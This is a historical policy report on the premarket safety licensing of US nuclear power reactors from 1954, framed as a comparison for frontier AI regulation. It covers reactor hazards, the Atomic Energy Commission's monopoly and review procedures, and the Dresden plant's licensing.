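# Licensing nuclear reactors before any major accident: the United States from 1954, and the comparison with AI

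## What could go wrong in a reactor, and who was responsible for it?

From 1954, a private company in the United States could own a nuclear reactor if the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, agreed. The company needed a construction permit before it could build and an operating license before it could load fuel. For each, the AEC examined the accidents the plant might have and the defenses against them. This was a premarket safety review, an official check that a product is safe enough, which its maker must pass before building, selling or using it. Congress set up the review before anyone had built a licensed commercial reactor, and so before one could have had an accident. Governments now face a similar decision about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. How far the reactor case can guide them depends a good deal on what the danger was and who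 was responsible for judging it.

### How a reactor makes heat

A nuclear power plant is mostly an ordinary steam plant. Heat boils water, and the steam turns a turbine that drives a generator. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the federal nuclear regulator, describes the postwar idea of atomic power as replacing coal or oil with nuclear fission as the source of heat.

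Fission is the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus. When a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes a nucleus of uranium 235, the nucleus usually breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three new neutrons. If one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, and so on, the result is a chain reaction. Few materials can sustain a chain reaction. Mazuzan and Walker name four that can serve as reactor fuel, and only uranium 235 occurs in nature in useful amounts. The other three, uranium 233 and two forms of plutonium, come from irradiating other heavy elements.

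Physicists describe the chain reaction by *k*, the ratio of fissions in one generation to fissions in the generation before. At *k* = 1 the power holds steady. Below 1 it dies away, and above 1 it grows. Operators adjust *k* with control rods, which contain materials such as boron or cadmium that absorb neutrons. Pulling the rods out of the core raises *k*, and pushing them in lowers it. Dropping all of them in at once, which engineers call a scram, stops the chain reaction within seconds.

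The fuel in most American power reactors is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes called fuel rods. A coolant, usually water, flows between the rods and carries off the heat. The water also slows neutrons down when they collide with it, and uranium 235 captures slow neutrons much more readily than fast ones. Engineers state a reactor's heat output in thermal megawatts and its electrical output, roughly a quarter to a third as much, in electric megawatts.

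Fission leaves behind lighter nuclei, called fission products. Most are radioactive, and they are the main reason a reactor can endanger people who live near it. They also give off heat as they decay, and the control rods cannot stop this heat. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, drawn from a Department of Energy handbook, a reactor that has been running at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70 megawatts of decay heat at the moment of shutdown. That falls to about 20 megawatts within the first hour and 10 within the first day, then declines much more slowly. The nuclear engineer Touran (2011) points out that in a large modern plant of 3,000 thermal megawatts, one percent of full power is still 30 million watts. Unlike a coal plant, which cools once the fire is out, a reactor needs working pumps and a supply of water for weeks after shutdown.

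### The two accidents reviewers feared

One danger was a runaway rise in power. When uranium 235 fissions, almost all the neutrons appear at once, but about one in 150 appears seconds later, when certain fission products decay. These delayed neutrons make it possible to control a reactor. Suppose *k* rises to 1.001. In a water-cooled reactor, a generation of prompt neutrons lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second or less. If every neutron were prompt, at least 10,000 generations would pass in a second, and the power would grow by a factor of at least 1.001^10,000, or more than 20,000. With the delayed neutrons, the power takes about a minute to triple, which leaves time for a person or a machine to push the rods in.

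The margin is thin, however. Once *k* passes roughly 1.0065, the chain reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and the power can climb faster than any mechanism can move a rod. Withdrawing a control rod too quickly might raise *k* that far, as might a sudden surge of cold water into the core. After that, only physical effects within the core can stop the rise in power. In a pressurized water reactor, the type that later became common, heating lowers *k* because the water thins out and slows fewer neutrons, while the hot fuel absorbs more of them without fission. Designers relied on this effect, but a large enough power surge could still melt fuel and flash water into steam, with enough force to burst the vessel, before the reaction died down.

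The other accident was a loss of cooling, which can happen even when the reactor shuts down perfectly. A pipe breaks or a valve sticks open, and water drains away from the core. The control rods drop and fission stops, but the decay heat continues with nothing to remove it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Core Damage* describes what happens next. The metal of the fuel rods, a form of zirconium, stays below 700°F in normal operation. At 1,500 to 1,800°F it begins to react with steam, which adds heat and produces hydrogen, a gas that can burn or explode. The fuel rods swell and split, releasing the radioactive gases that had collected inside them. If cooling does not return, the uranium fuel melts at around 5,200°F. A large enough mass of molten fuel could then melt through the steel vessel that holds the core.

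A runaway is over in seconds or less, so the reactor's design has to protect against it. A loss of cooling unfolds over minutes or hours, and people can stop it or make it worse. It is also more serious in larger plants, because decay heat rises in proportion to power. By the late 1960s, when utilities were ordering many more and much bigger reactors, there was a bitter public dispute over how reliable emergency cooling systems were.

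Neither accident could make a power reactor explode like an atomic bomb. A bomb needs nearly pure fissionable material, forced together so quickly that many generations of fission occur before the material flies apart. Most power reactor fuel contains only a few percent uranium 235, and it sits in separate rods with coolant between them. A runaway chain reaction heats and disrupts such a core after releasing a tiny fraction of a bomb's energy. Some early designs used much richer fuel and needed their own analysis, but they also had no means of holding the material together. The explosions that reviewers had to consider came from steam, hydrogen or burning metal. These could wreck a plant, but the danger to people outside it was the radioactive material an explosion might release.

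### Why the same accident can do very different harm

Three barriers separate the fission products from the public: the metal of the fuel rods, the steel vessel with its closed loop of coolant pipes, and the containment, a sealed structure around the whole reactor meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The containment has to withstand the pressure of all the steam from a broken pipe, and valves must close off the many pipes that pass through its walls. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the second unit's containment was 193 feet high, with reinforced concrete walls 4 feet thick. The government's wartime production reactors had no containment. Their builders relied on distance, and Mazuzan and Walker list isolation among the main reasons for putting them at Hanford, in a thinly settled part of Washington State.

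How much radioactive material escapes depends on which barriers fail, how long they fail for, and the chemistry of each element. Xenon and krypton are gases and leave damaged fuel easily. Iodine and cesium vaporize when the fuel is hot, though water can trap much of both. Most of the plutonium stays in the fuel. Which elements escape matters for health. Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid gland, but half of it decays every eight days, whereas cesium 137 can contaminate land for decades.

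After that, the weather determines how the radioactive cloud spreads. A brisk wind spreads it thinly. On a still night, a layer of warm air can keep it concentrated near the ground, and rain can wash much of it out over a single district. Wind direction determines whether it reaches a city or an empty lake. Reviewers therefore needed to know about the reactor's surroundings as well as the reactor itself. A report by ORNL, the government laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on one of its experimental reactors covers the distribution of the nearby population, vital industries, local climate, the spread of airborne radioactivity, ground water and bedrock, and includes an appendix of data for a "catastrophe".

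A reactor can be ruined without causing a public disaster. About half the core of one reactor at Three Mile Island melted in 1979, yet no major release of dangerous radiation followed, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator. In 1957, the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740, estimated the injuries and property damage if the barriers failed and the wind was unfavorable. It assumed the worst conceivable accident at a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts. The study also judged such a catastrophe extremely unlikely, though there was no record of power-plant accidents from which to calculate the odds.

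### Who was responsible

The company that owned a plant had to run it safely, but the AEC decided whether the company could build and run it. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to take charge of the atomic bomb program, and it took over the wartime plants and laboratories on January 1, 1947 (Buck 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*). The 1954 law left it responsible for making nuclear weapons, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from that power's hazards. Walker, who was the NRC's own historian, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible" (Walker 2000, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*). Both adjectives have some truth to them, because the people who developed reactors knew most about how they might fail but also had the strongest reasons to see them built.

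The president appointed the AEC's five commissioners to staggered five-year terms. They set its policy and made the final decisions on licenses, while a general manager ran daily operations and supervised the staff. After the 1954 Act, the AEC formed a regulatory staff to write rules and examine applications. A panel of part-time outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (the Safeguards Committee), separately reviewed each proposed power reactor and advised the commissioners.

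Much of the AEC's technical knowledge was in its national laboratories, which universities and companies ran under contract. Argonne, near Chicago, led the development of reactors and built several of its experimental machines at a remote testing station in Idaho. Its engineers drew a token amount of electricity from a reactor there on December 20, 1951. Oak Ridge combined reactor work with research in chemistry, metallurgy and biology. Brookhaven, on Long Island, concentrated on nonmilitary science and later carried out the WASH-740 study. Mazuzan and Walker note that the contracts also gave industry its only practical way to learn the basics at a time when the law barred private ownership of reactors. General Electric ran the Hanford reactors for the government and later sold power reactors of its own. When licensing began, the AEC therefore did not depend on applicants to explain the technology.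 It had owned every reactor in the country's atomic program, and some of the applicants' suppliers had learned the business as its contractors.

Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". All atomic energy bills in either house went to the committee, and it was the only joint committee of Congress that could receive bills and recommend them for passage. Like the AEC, it had a double role, pressing the agency to develop nuclear power faster and criticizing it when safety decisions looked careless.

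### What "before any major accident" means

In this report, "before any major accident" means before a major accident at a licensed commercial power plant. By 1954 the government had already run reactors for more than a decade, and experimental reactors had been damaged. The first chain reaction took place in Chicago on December 2, 1942, and according to the NRC's chronology, the first large reactor at Hanford started up in September 1944.

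That experience left large gaps in what engineers knew in the mid-1950s. Walker's list of them includes how radiation changes reactor materials, how long steel lasts under stress inside a reactor, and how water reacts with hot uranium or aluminum. Officials and manufacturers thought a disaster was very unlikely but did not rule it out. Francis McCune, who headed General Electric's atomic products business, told the Joint Committee in 1954 that accidents might occur no matter how careful the industry was.

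"Major" also needs a limit. Licensed plants had serious mishaps before 1979, including a partial fuel melt at the Fermi plant in Michigan in 1966 and a seven-hour fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, which a worker started with a candle while checking for air leaks. Neither caused a large release of radioactivity. The NRC ranks Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, and it came 25 years after the law that began licensing. The main dates are these:

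- August 1, 1946: President Harry Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act, which created the AEC.
- 1954: Congress passed the second Atomic Energy Act, which opened reactors to private owners under license.
- 1957: The AEC issued the first operating license for a private power reactor.
- 1957: Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which combined compulsory insurance for reactor owners with a government indemnity and a cap on liability.
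- 1962: The AEC adopted written criteria for reactor sites.
- 1971: The AEC adopted the General Design Criteria, its minimum requirements for the design of power reactors.
- October 11, 1974: President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split the AEC.
- January 19, 1975: The NRC opened and took over the licensing of reactors.
- March 28, 1979: A reactor at Three Mile Island lost its cooling water and part of its core melted.

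## Why did permission come before the industry?

In 1953, no American company could lawfully own a power reactor. Congress had made atomic energy a government monopoly in 1946, and the licenses it created in 1954 relaxed that monopoly. This largely explains why safety review came before the industry. No private reactor owners existed to resist it, and the companies that hoped to become owners were asking for more freedom than they had.

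### What the government owned

The monopoly rested on the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Section 5 made the AEC the owner of all "fissionable material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, including any made later. A private researcher could hold some with the AEC's consent but could not own it. Section 4 barred anyone but the AEC from owning a plant that produced such material, except for research equipment too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

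The ban on private production of fissionable material applied to power reactors as well as weapons factories. Most of the uranium in a typical power reactor is uranium 238, and some of it turns into plutonium, a fissionable material, as the reactor runs. Private parties could hold natural uranium under license, but using it as fuel would not have avoided the ban, because plutonium forms in that fuel too.

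The government also controlled the knowledge. Section 10 created a category of secrets called "restricted data", which covered the use of fissionable material to produce power as well as the design of bombs. An engineer without clearance could see only what the AEC had chosen to publish. Before he could get clearance, the Federal Bureau of Investigation had to report on his "character, associations, and loyalty". Anyone who passed restricted data to another person with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

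Mazuzan and Walker trace the government's monopoly on atomic energy to the wartime bomb project and the hope of keeping atomic weapons out of Soviet hands. Fear of reactor accidents had little to do with it. The main dispute in 1946 was whether civilians or soldiers should run the program. Some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had spent their careers opposing big government, championed state ownership of atomic energy.

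Even so, the 1946 Act provided for civilian licenses with a safety condition. Under section 7, the AEC could license a peaceful use of atomic energy after reporting on its likely effects and giving Congress ninety days in session to consider the report. Licensees had to be equipped to meet the AEC's safety standards. The same condition applied to anyone who received fissionable material for research. The AEC had to take the material back from users who broke the rules. But a section 7 license could not cover private production of fissionable material, which ruled out most power reactors.

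### How companies got inside

The AEC made a first, small opening to industry in October 1947, when its first chairman, David Lilienthal, spoke to a business audience in Detroit. He said that atomic power lay far in the future, but announced that a group of industrialists would be allowed to look over the agency's secret work for commercial possibilities. The group, led by Detroit Edison president James Parker, spent a year reviewing the work and then asked the AEC to publish more. Mazuzan and Walker think the review's most useful result was that influential executives had now seen the program.

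The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and weapons work took priority again. Lilienthal left office in February 1950 and complained in *Collier's* magazine that "no Soviet industrial monopoly is more completely owned by the state" than the American industrial atom.

The arms race also gave companies something to offer the government. In 1950 Charles Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company proposed that his firm build reactors at its own expense to make electricity and plutonium. Monsanto would sell the plutonium to the government, which needed more for weapons, and the income would offset the high cost of atomic electricity. Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical submitted a similar plan.

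The AEC responded in January 1951 with the Industrial Participation Program, which let companies study reactors but not own them. The AEC gave selected company engineers security clearances and access to its reactor data, and asked each group to report on whether its preferred design was feasible. Commonwealth Edison of Chicago joined, as did a team from the Bechtel Corporation and Pacific Gas and Electric, and more companies joined in a second round in 1952. They examined reactors cooled by sodium, helium and water.

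The Joint Committee held a month of public hearings in the summer of 1953. Walker reports that the companies' spokesmen told the committee that industrial progress was possible only if the government eased its limits on technical information. Most witnesses also thought that industry could not pay for development alone.

The power plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, gave private companies about as large a role as the 1946 law allowed. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, trace it to a planned reactor for an aircraft carrier. The Eisenhower administration dropped the naval project as too expensive, and the AEC kept the design without its naval features. Westinghouse designed the plant, while the Duquesne Light Company of Pittsburgh provided the site and the turbine and agreed to buy the steam. The AEC still owned the reactor.

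The push to go further came mostly from foreign policy. The United States had plenty of coal and oil, and it seemed unlikely to need atomic electricity for at least a generation. But officials worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to offer the technology to countries that needed it sooner. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations on December 8, 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would receive fissionable material from the nuclear powers and put it to peaceful use. According to Holl and colleagues, he regarded American nuclear expertise as a "wasting asset", because other countries would acquire their own in time. Two months after the speech, he asked Congress to let private companies own reactors.

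### What the 1954 Act opened and what it kept

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own reactors under license, gave them a way to get restricted data, and allowed patents on civilian inventions. To stop the AEC's former contractors from monopolizing the market, Congress required the owners of certain patents to license them to competitors during the first five years.

The argument over the bill was about who should profit. Many Democrats wanted the government to build power reactors itself and objected to giving private utilities a technology that taxpayers had paid for. The debate included one of the longest Senate filibusters up to that time.

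The AEC and most of the companies thought it impractical for the government to own the fuel in a privately owned reactor. The Joint Committee insisted on government ownership because it believed that Congress would never let private parties own enough material to make weapons. Section 52 therefore kept all "special nuclear material", the new name for fissionable material, as government property that companies would borrow. When the AEC invited utilities to build demonstration plants in January 1955, it offered, among other inducements, to waive the charge for using this fuel for seven years.

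Owning the fuel gave the AEC an unusual means of enforcement. Under section 186, it could take the fuel back as soon as it revoked a license. In cases of extreme importance to safety or defense, it could also enter the plant and run it before following the usual legal procedures.

Section 101 made it unlawful to build, own or use a reactor without a license, and the next few sections created two main kinds of license. Section 103 covered commercial plants. The AEC could issue a commercial license only after finding in writing that the type of reactor had "practical value", which the agency and the Joint Committee took to mean that it could compete on cost with other sources of power. No design could yet do that, so the AEC licensed the early power plants under section 104, which was for medical reactors, research and demonstrations.

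The choice of section affected how strictly the AEC was supposed to regulate. For demonstration plants, section 104 called for "the minimum amount of such regulations" that would let the AEC meet its duties on safety and defense. The AEC licensed large power stations, some of them close to cities, under this instruction.

Section 182 required applicants to supply enough information for the AEC to find that the plant would "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define "adequate", set a limit on the odds of an accident, or list the equipment a plant must have. Eisenhower had asked for flexibility, and legislators were wary of writing rigid rules for a technology that was still changing, so they left the standards to the AEC.

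Section 189 let anyone whose interest the case might affect ask for a hearing when the AEC granted, amended, suspended or revoked a license. The losing side could go to court. This was ordinary procedure for a federal agency in 1954, and it only later became the main way for opponents to fight a plant.

### Did the monopoly cause the safety review?

One argument is that permission came first because the government held the fuel and knowledge needed to build a power reactor. Private industry could begin only if the government released both. Because the government was lending its property, it could set terms for its use, and safety became one of them.

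The wording of the 1954 Act supports much of this. In its opening findings, Congress declared that the use of "property of the United States" by others "must be regulated", partly to protect public health and safety. Section 53 listed the conditions attached to borrowed fuel. One barred terms that would let a user build an atomic weapon, and the next required users to follow the AEC's safety standards.

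The last step in the argument is the weakest, because an owner who can impose conditions still needs a reason to make safety one of them. The history of the Act shows little sign that Congress thought much about that choice. George Norris, the Joint Committee's lawyer, took the licensing provisions "almost verbatim" from the Communications Act of 1934, the law that governs radio and telephones. Broadcasters already needed one permission to build a station and another to operate it. The two-step reactor license came from that requirement, and nobody had designed it around the dangers of a reactor.

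The borrowing is less of a problem for the argument about ownership. The 1934 Act let private broadcasters use radio channels for limited periods without owning them. Section 183 of the 1954 Act treated nuclear fuel similarly, giving a licensee no right to it beyond the terms of the license. Broadcasting law was a natural model for a lawyer who needed a way to lend out something the government controlled. The safety condition also predated the borrowing. Licensees had been subject to one since 1946 under section 7, which the notes to the U.S. Congress' *2015 US Code* (2015) match with the licensing chapter of the 1954 Act.

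The government began reviewing reactors in advance because the people in charge of the program thought a single bad accident could endanger a city. It still owned every power and production reactor at the time, and no company was in a position to apply for one, so the review cannot have started as a condition for letting private industry in. In June 1947 the AEC set up a committee of outside experts to examine the hazards of its own reactors. By 1951 it required its contractors to submit a hazards report on each planned reactor, in most cases before it decided whether to build at the chosen site.

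The monopoly did make licensing much easier to introduce, because the AEC could extend its existing reviews to private applicants instead of inventing a process. It had owned the first reactors, so by 1954 it had seven years' experience of reviewing designs and a committee that already knew the subject. William Mitchell, the AEC's general counsel, told the Joint Committee in 1955 that the agency's safety record owed much to the reviewing committee's strict criteria.

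Congress and the administration also wanted as little regulation as they could safely have. In March 1953 the National Security Council, which advises the president on defense and foreign policy, expected state governments to take on "increasing responsibility for safety aspects of reactor operation". Eisenhower's message to Congress in 1954 asked for "minimum safety and security regulations". The House and Senate reports on the bill said that wider participation in nuclear power need not endanger the public. Mazuzan and Walker found that legislators hardly discussed the dangers. Soon after the Act passed, AEC commissioner Willard Libby said his great worry was that unnecessary regulation would kill atomic power at birth.

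Industry also put up little resistance to licensing itself. Companies could not yet own a reactor at all, so they had good reason to accept even a demanding license. Alfred Iddles, president of the equipment maker Babcock and Wilcox, did warn that the licensing provisions and government ownership of fuel would put off investors. But Francis McCune of General Electric told the committee that atomic energy would inevitably be "one of the most heavily regulated of all American industries", and that clear rules mattered most.

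When the AEC's staff drafted its licensing rules in 1954 and 1955, they left out X-ray generators and cyclotrons, which accelerate particles for research, although both could injure people. The staff reasoned that the United States had no monopoly on the know-how, that the machines could make very little bomb material, and that trained people in medicine and research already ran them. They also noted that the AEC had never licensed these machines. The comparison with reactors is imperfect, because an X-ray machine cannot contaminate a district. Still, the AEC saw no strong reason to require permission on health grounds where private users were already established and no government secret was at stake.

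### What happened when the government gave up the fuel

On August 26, 1964, Congress passed the Private Ownership Act, which ended compulsory government ownership of special nuclear material and moved power companies toward owning their fuel over the following years. The government's power to demand a safety review did not weaken, as it should have if it had depended on government ownership of the fuel. According to the notes in the federal code, Congress repealed the finding about the use of government property. Congress also repealed section 52, but section 101, "License Required", is still in the *Atomic Energy Act updated 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

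Licensing survived because it had a second legal basis from the start. Other findings in the 1954 Act tied regulation to interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate, and one cited the need to protect against "possible interstate damage" from reactors. Congress could probably have required reactor licenses in 1954 even if private companies had owned all the fuel.

Government ownership therefore mattered more politically than legally. Congress had to pass a law before a private industry could exist, and the industry's supporters wanted that law to pass. Congress could include a safety condition in a bill that was mainly about promoting the industry. If companies had already been running reactors, Congress would have had to restrict a lawful business to impose the same condition, very likely against its opposition and without an accident to cite as a reason.

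### Britain had the monopoly but not the license

In Britain, too, the state controlled atomic energy after the war. The government built the first reactors itself, and in 1954 it handed the program to a public corporation, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority. Calder Hall, the Authority's first nuclear power station, began supplying the public grid in October 1956. Construction of the first stations for the nationalized electricity industry started the following year.

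Britain had no nuclear safety statute requiring reactors to be licensed until Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act of 1959, less than two years after the October 1957 fire in a military reactor at Windscale, in the north of England. The Act exempted the UK Atomic Energy Authority's own reactors, including those at Windscale.

State ownership alone, then, did not lead to licensing. While reactors stayed in the public sector, British officials could handle safety inside the organizations that built and ran them, much as the AEC did before 1954. The American government was about to hand reactors to companies it did not control, so it needed a legal way to direct them. This difference supports the view that private entry made licensing come earlier.

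The British dates also fit two other explanations. The fire may have prompted the law, or Parliament may have acted because reactors were spreading beyond the Authority to the electricity boards by 1959. The Act dealt with insurance as well as safety, which fits the explanation about new operators. Because the fire and the new operators came within a couple of years of each other, the British case cannot show how long Parliament would have waited without an accident.

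## How did a company get a reactor licensed?

When President Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 30, 1954, the AEC had no central office for regulating reactors and no rules for licensing private ones. That October, its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, put Harold Price, one of the agency's lawyers, in charge of setting up the office and writing the rules. Price's group discussed its drafts with utilities, equipment makers, chemical companies and research organizations in March 1955, and the main rule on reactors took effect on February 18, 1956. Consolidated Edison of New York and Commonwealth Edison of Chicago applied to build power reactors in 1955, while Price's group was still drafting the rule.

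### The reviewers

The Safeguards Committee, whose members worked part-time, could not handle the extra work alone. Mazuzan and Walker count seven full meetings between the spring of 1954 and April 1955, compared with twenty in the six years from 1947 to 1953. In April 1955 the AEC therefore created a full-time staff to evaluate reactor hazards. When this group moved into Price's new Division of Civilian Application that autumn, it had a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries. Within a year the group, by then called the Hazards Evaluation Branch, had fourteen professionals and five clerical assistants.

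Their division both issued licenses and promoted civilian atomic energy. One of its branches worked out what regulations the AEC needed and also helped companies that wanted to enter the business. The staff paper proposing the division mentioned safety once, in a list of things to check that also included technology, security and financing.

The branch and the Safeguards Committee were supposed to review each reactor separately, but from late summer 1956 to mid-1957 they shared a leader. Rogers McCullough, the committee's chairman, took leave from the Monsanto Chemical Company to become Price's deputy for hazards evaluation, and he remained chairman while he held the post. Some committee members were uneasy about this, with good reason, since the man in charge of the staff's review also chaired the committee meant to check it independently.

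### From the first meeting to the permit

An applicant usually met the staff many times before filing. The staff explained that the company was responsible for safety, identified technical problems it would have to solve, and passed on research from the AEC's laboratories. A weak proposal was probably more likely to be changed at this stage than formally refused later. Through these meetings, the reviewers also helped shape many of the applications they later judged.

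Once the company filed its application, Price's division entered it on the docket and checked that it was complete. The application had to cover the company's finances and technical qualifications, the earliest and latest completion dates, the fuel requested and any secret information involved. Other divisions then reviewed it. One examined the finances, for example, and another worked out how much fuel the plant would need.

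The most important document was the hazards summary report, in which the applicant described the reactor, the site, the plant's possible accidents and the defenses against them. Price took most of the required contents from the reports that the AEC already demanded of its own contractors. Designers had to list every known hazardous feature, along with the experiments, calculations and assumptions used to assess it. They also had to estimate how much radioactive material a failure might release and what damage it would do. For the site, they had to say where liquids would drain after a major accident, what earthquakes of different strengths might do to the plant, and which vital industries and defense installations lay within range.

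The Hazards Evaluation Branch and the Safeguards Committee each studied this report, mainly looking for plausible accidents that the designers had missed. Mazuzan and Walker call the two reviews the heart of the process. The committee may not have reviewed every application, however. In its January 1957 report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) said it asked for the committee's views before issuing a construction permit only "in unique or unusually complex cases". That probably included nearly all power reactors, since almost every one was a new design.

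Price's division then wrote a staff paper recommending a decision. The AEC's general counsel reviewed the paper, which then went to the five commissioners with the committee's appraisal. If they approved, Price issued the construction permit.

### How little the tests fixed

Under the regulation, the AEC could grant a license only if it found "reasonable assurance" that the applicant would comply with the regulations. It also had to find that the applicant was "technically and financially qualified" to build and run the plant, and that granting the license would not harm national defense or endanger the public.

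The financial test had a safety purpose, because members of the Joint Committee thought that a company short of money might cut corners in construction. But the regulation did not specify how strong a containment had to be, how far a reactor had to be from a town, or how unlikely an accident had to be. The requirement to "comply with the regulations" added little, since the regulations contained few technical requirements for reactors. The AEC did set numerical limits on radiation, which took effect on February 28, 1957, but these covered workers' exposure and the release of radioactive material in ordinary operation. It set no numerical limits for accidents, which were the harder problem.

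The AEC defended this vagueness by arguing that designs differed so much that a rule written for one might be useless or harmful for the next, and that engineers still had wide gaps in their knowledge. Kenneth Fields, who succeeded Nichols as general manager, told the Joint Committee in 1957 that the staff could name the factors to consider and give general guides for some of them. The agency hoped to eventually write standards detailed enough for a designer to know in advance what would pass, and it adopted written criteria in the following decade.

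That defense is persuasive up to a point, but the AEC in effect left a small staff and a part-time committee to define "adequate protection." The quality of the review depended almost entirely on how good those people were and how freely they could object.

### Building first and answering later

The regulation also let the AEC issue a construction permit before it had all the technical information. For this conditional permit, the staff needed reasonable assurance that the company could build the plant without undue risk to the public and would supply the missing information later. In early 1956 Fields told the Joint Committee that the AEC would probably have to make this exception for all the demonstration power reactors for the next few years.

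Fields's case was reasonable because nobody could complete the design of a new kind of reactor before starting the project, and research during construction would answer some of the open questions. A plant without fuel cannot release fission products, so leaving a question open during construction put no one outside the plant at risk. Before loading fuel, the company had to submit a final hazards summary report, and the branch and the committee reviewed the plant again. AEC inspectors visited during construction and watched the trial runs. The company had a strong incentive to settle the open questions because it would not get an operating license otherwise.

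By the time the AEC decided whether to grant an operating license, the company would have spent tens of millions of dollars. Reviewers might then accept a site or containment that they would have rejected at the design stage. The AEC maintained that a conditional permit left the final safety decision entirely open. But Mazuzan and Walker list some assurance of getting an operating license among the permit's benefits to a company, and the permit also came with a guaranteed supply of fuel. The more confidence a permit gave investors, the harder it would be for the AEC to refuse the license later. Opponents of a reactor near Detroit raised this problem in 1956.

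### What outsiders could see

The AEC opened a Public Document Room in Washington in 1956, where anyone could read records of applications, permits and hearings. It left out the staff's safety analysis and the Safeguards Committee's report because it treated both as internal documents. It also held its meetings with applicants and the commissioners' meetings on licenses in private, and did not release the minutes. Even the Joint Committee did not routinely learn what the staff and the Safeguards Committee had recommended.

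An outsider could ask for a hearing, but had little to base the request on until the AEC had issued the permit. Closed files may have let engineers speak more frankly about a design's faults, but they also prevented outsiders from knowing whether the commissioners had followed their experts' advice. This secrecy mattered more because there were so few written standards against which an outsider could check a plant.

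### Operators and fuel

Reactor operators needed licenses too, although the AEC had not wanted this. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told the Joint Committee in 1954 that a plant's management should be responsible for its own operators. Senator John Bricker replied that pulling the wrong lever might concern the whole community, and Strauss gave way. In April 1955 Strauss suggested asking Congress to drop the requirement. Price advised against it, pointing out that the rule would at first affect only four people, who ran a research reactor at North Carolina State College.

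Price's rule required an operating test and a medical examination. It let employers judge whether an operator was reliable, as the government let airlines do with their pilots. Price reasoned that companies with so much money invested in their plants would choose operators carefully. By the end of 1956, 27 people held operators' licenses.

Price applied the same reasoning to the fuel. An early draft of the rule on special nuclear material required double-entry accounts, physical inventories and detailed protective measures. The commissioners found it too exacting, and the next draft left these out. Price argued that companies would guard the material without being told how, because it was "more valuable than gold" and they would have to pay for any they lost. Strauss pointed out that an enemy might want it for a bomb and would not care about breaking American law, but the rule went through.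 Owners did have a good deal to lose, but Price's argument is weaker for theft by an enemy or a large accident, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

### The promotional side

In January 1955, while Price was drafting the safety rules, the AEC opened the Power Demonstration Reactor Program with an invitation to build demonstration plants. Utilities had shown little immediate interest in building reactors at their own expense. The AEC offered free use of the fuel, some free research in its own laboratories, and a fixed sum toward other research. The fixed sum limited the government's spending and left the company to pay for overruns.

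Four groups sent in proposals by the April deadline. A five-person board from the Division of Reactor Development judged each proposal on its likely contribution to competitive nuclear power, its cost to the AEC, the financial risk the company would take, the company's competence, and the company's assurances that it would not abandon the project. Safety was not one of the criteria, presumably because the licensing review would deal with it.

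The separation was not complete. The same division advised Price on whether license applicants were technically competent. It also ran the AEC's research on reactor safety, and Price's staff could ask it for information but had no control over the program. The AEC had practical reasons for this, since there were few reactor experts, but it meant that the licensing staff got part of its evidence from colleagues whose main job was to get reactors built.

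Holl and colleagues also write that the more the AEC helped a project, the more the project became a government reactor with a private partner, but that giving less help reduced the AEC's influence over the direction of the technology. Licensing gave the AEC a say over safety even when a company took no research money. Commonwealth Edison was one of the first companies in that position.

### Dresden, 1955 to 1960

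Commonwealth Edison led a group that proposed a reactor at Dresden, Illinois, in the first round of the demonstration program. In August 1955 the group withdrew its request for research aid and went ahead privately, with General Electric as designer. The General Electric Review (1955), the manufacturer's magazine, announced a plant that would generate 180 megawatts of electricity, 47 miles southwest of Chicago, at an estimated cost of $45 million. The plant's boiling water reactor would turn water to steam in the core and send some of that steam directly to the turbine, which saved part of the cost of separate steam generators.

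The Atomic Energy Commission's *License No. DPR-2*, Dresden's operating license, dates the application to March 31, 1955, nearly eleven months before the reactor rule took effect. The company amended the application four times over the following year. The commission's minutes of a closed meeting show that Frank Pittman, Price's deputy, presented a staff paper recommending permits for both Commonwealth Edison and Consolidated Edison, along with enough fuel for forty years. The commission issued both permits on May 4, 1956. The N.Z. Press Association's *Private Atom Power Stations In U.S* described them as approval for the country's first large private atomic power stations.

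Much of the detailed safety analysis came after the permit. Earlier filings had covered the general features of the plant and its site. According to General Electric (1958), the AEC received the "preliminary" hazards summary report on September 3, 1957, sixteen months after the permit. Construction was under way by then. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave its opinion of the containment vessel in a letter of November 4, *Dresden Nuclear Power Station* (1957), when builders were already putting the vessel up. The committee thought it would hold the applicant's "maximum credible accident", the worst accident plausible enough to design against. If the committee had found the vessel too weak, the company would have had to make expensive changes.

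At the AEC's request, General Electric sent the agency further information in August 1958 about an accident during start-up and about a loss of coolant. The AEC's staff sent the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards four reports on the Dresden plant between October 1957 and February 1959. On May 18, 1959, the committee concluded in *Commonwealth Edison Company* (1959) that the plant could start up and run "without undue risk to the public".

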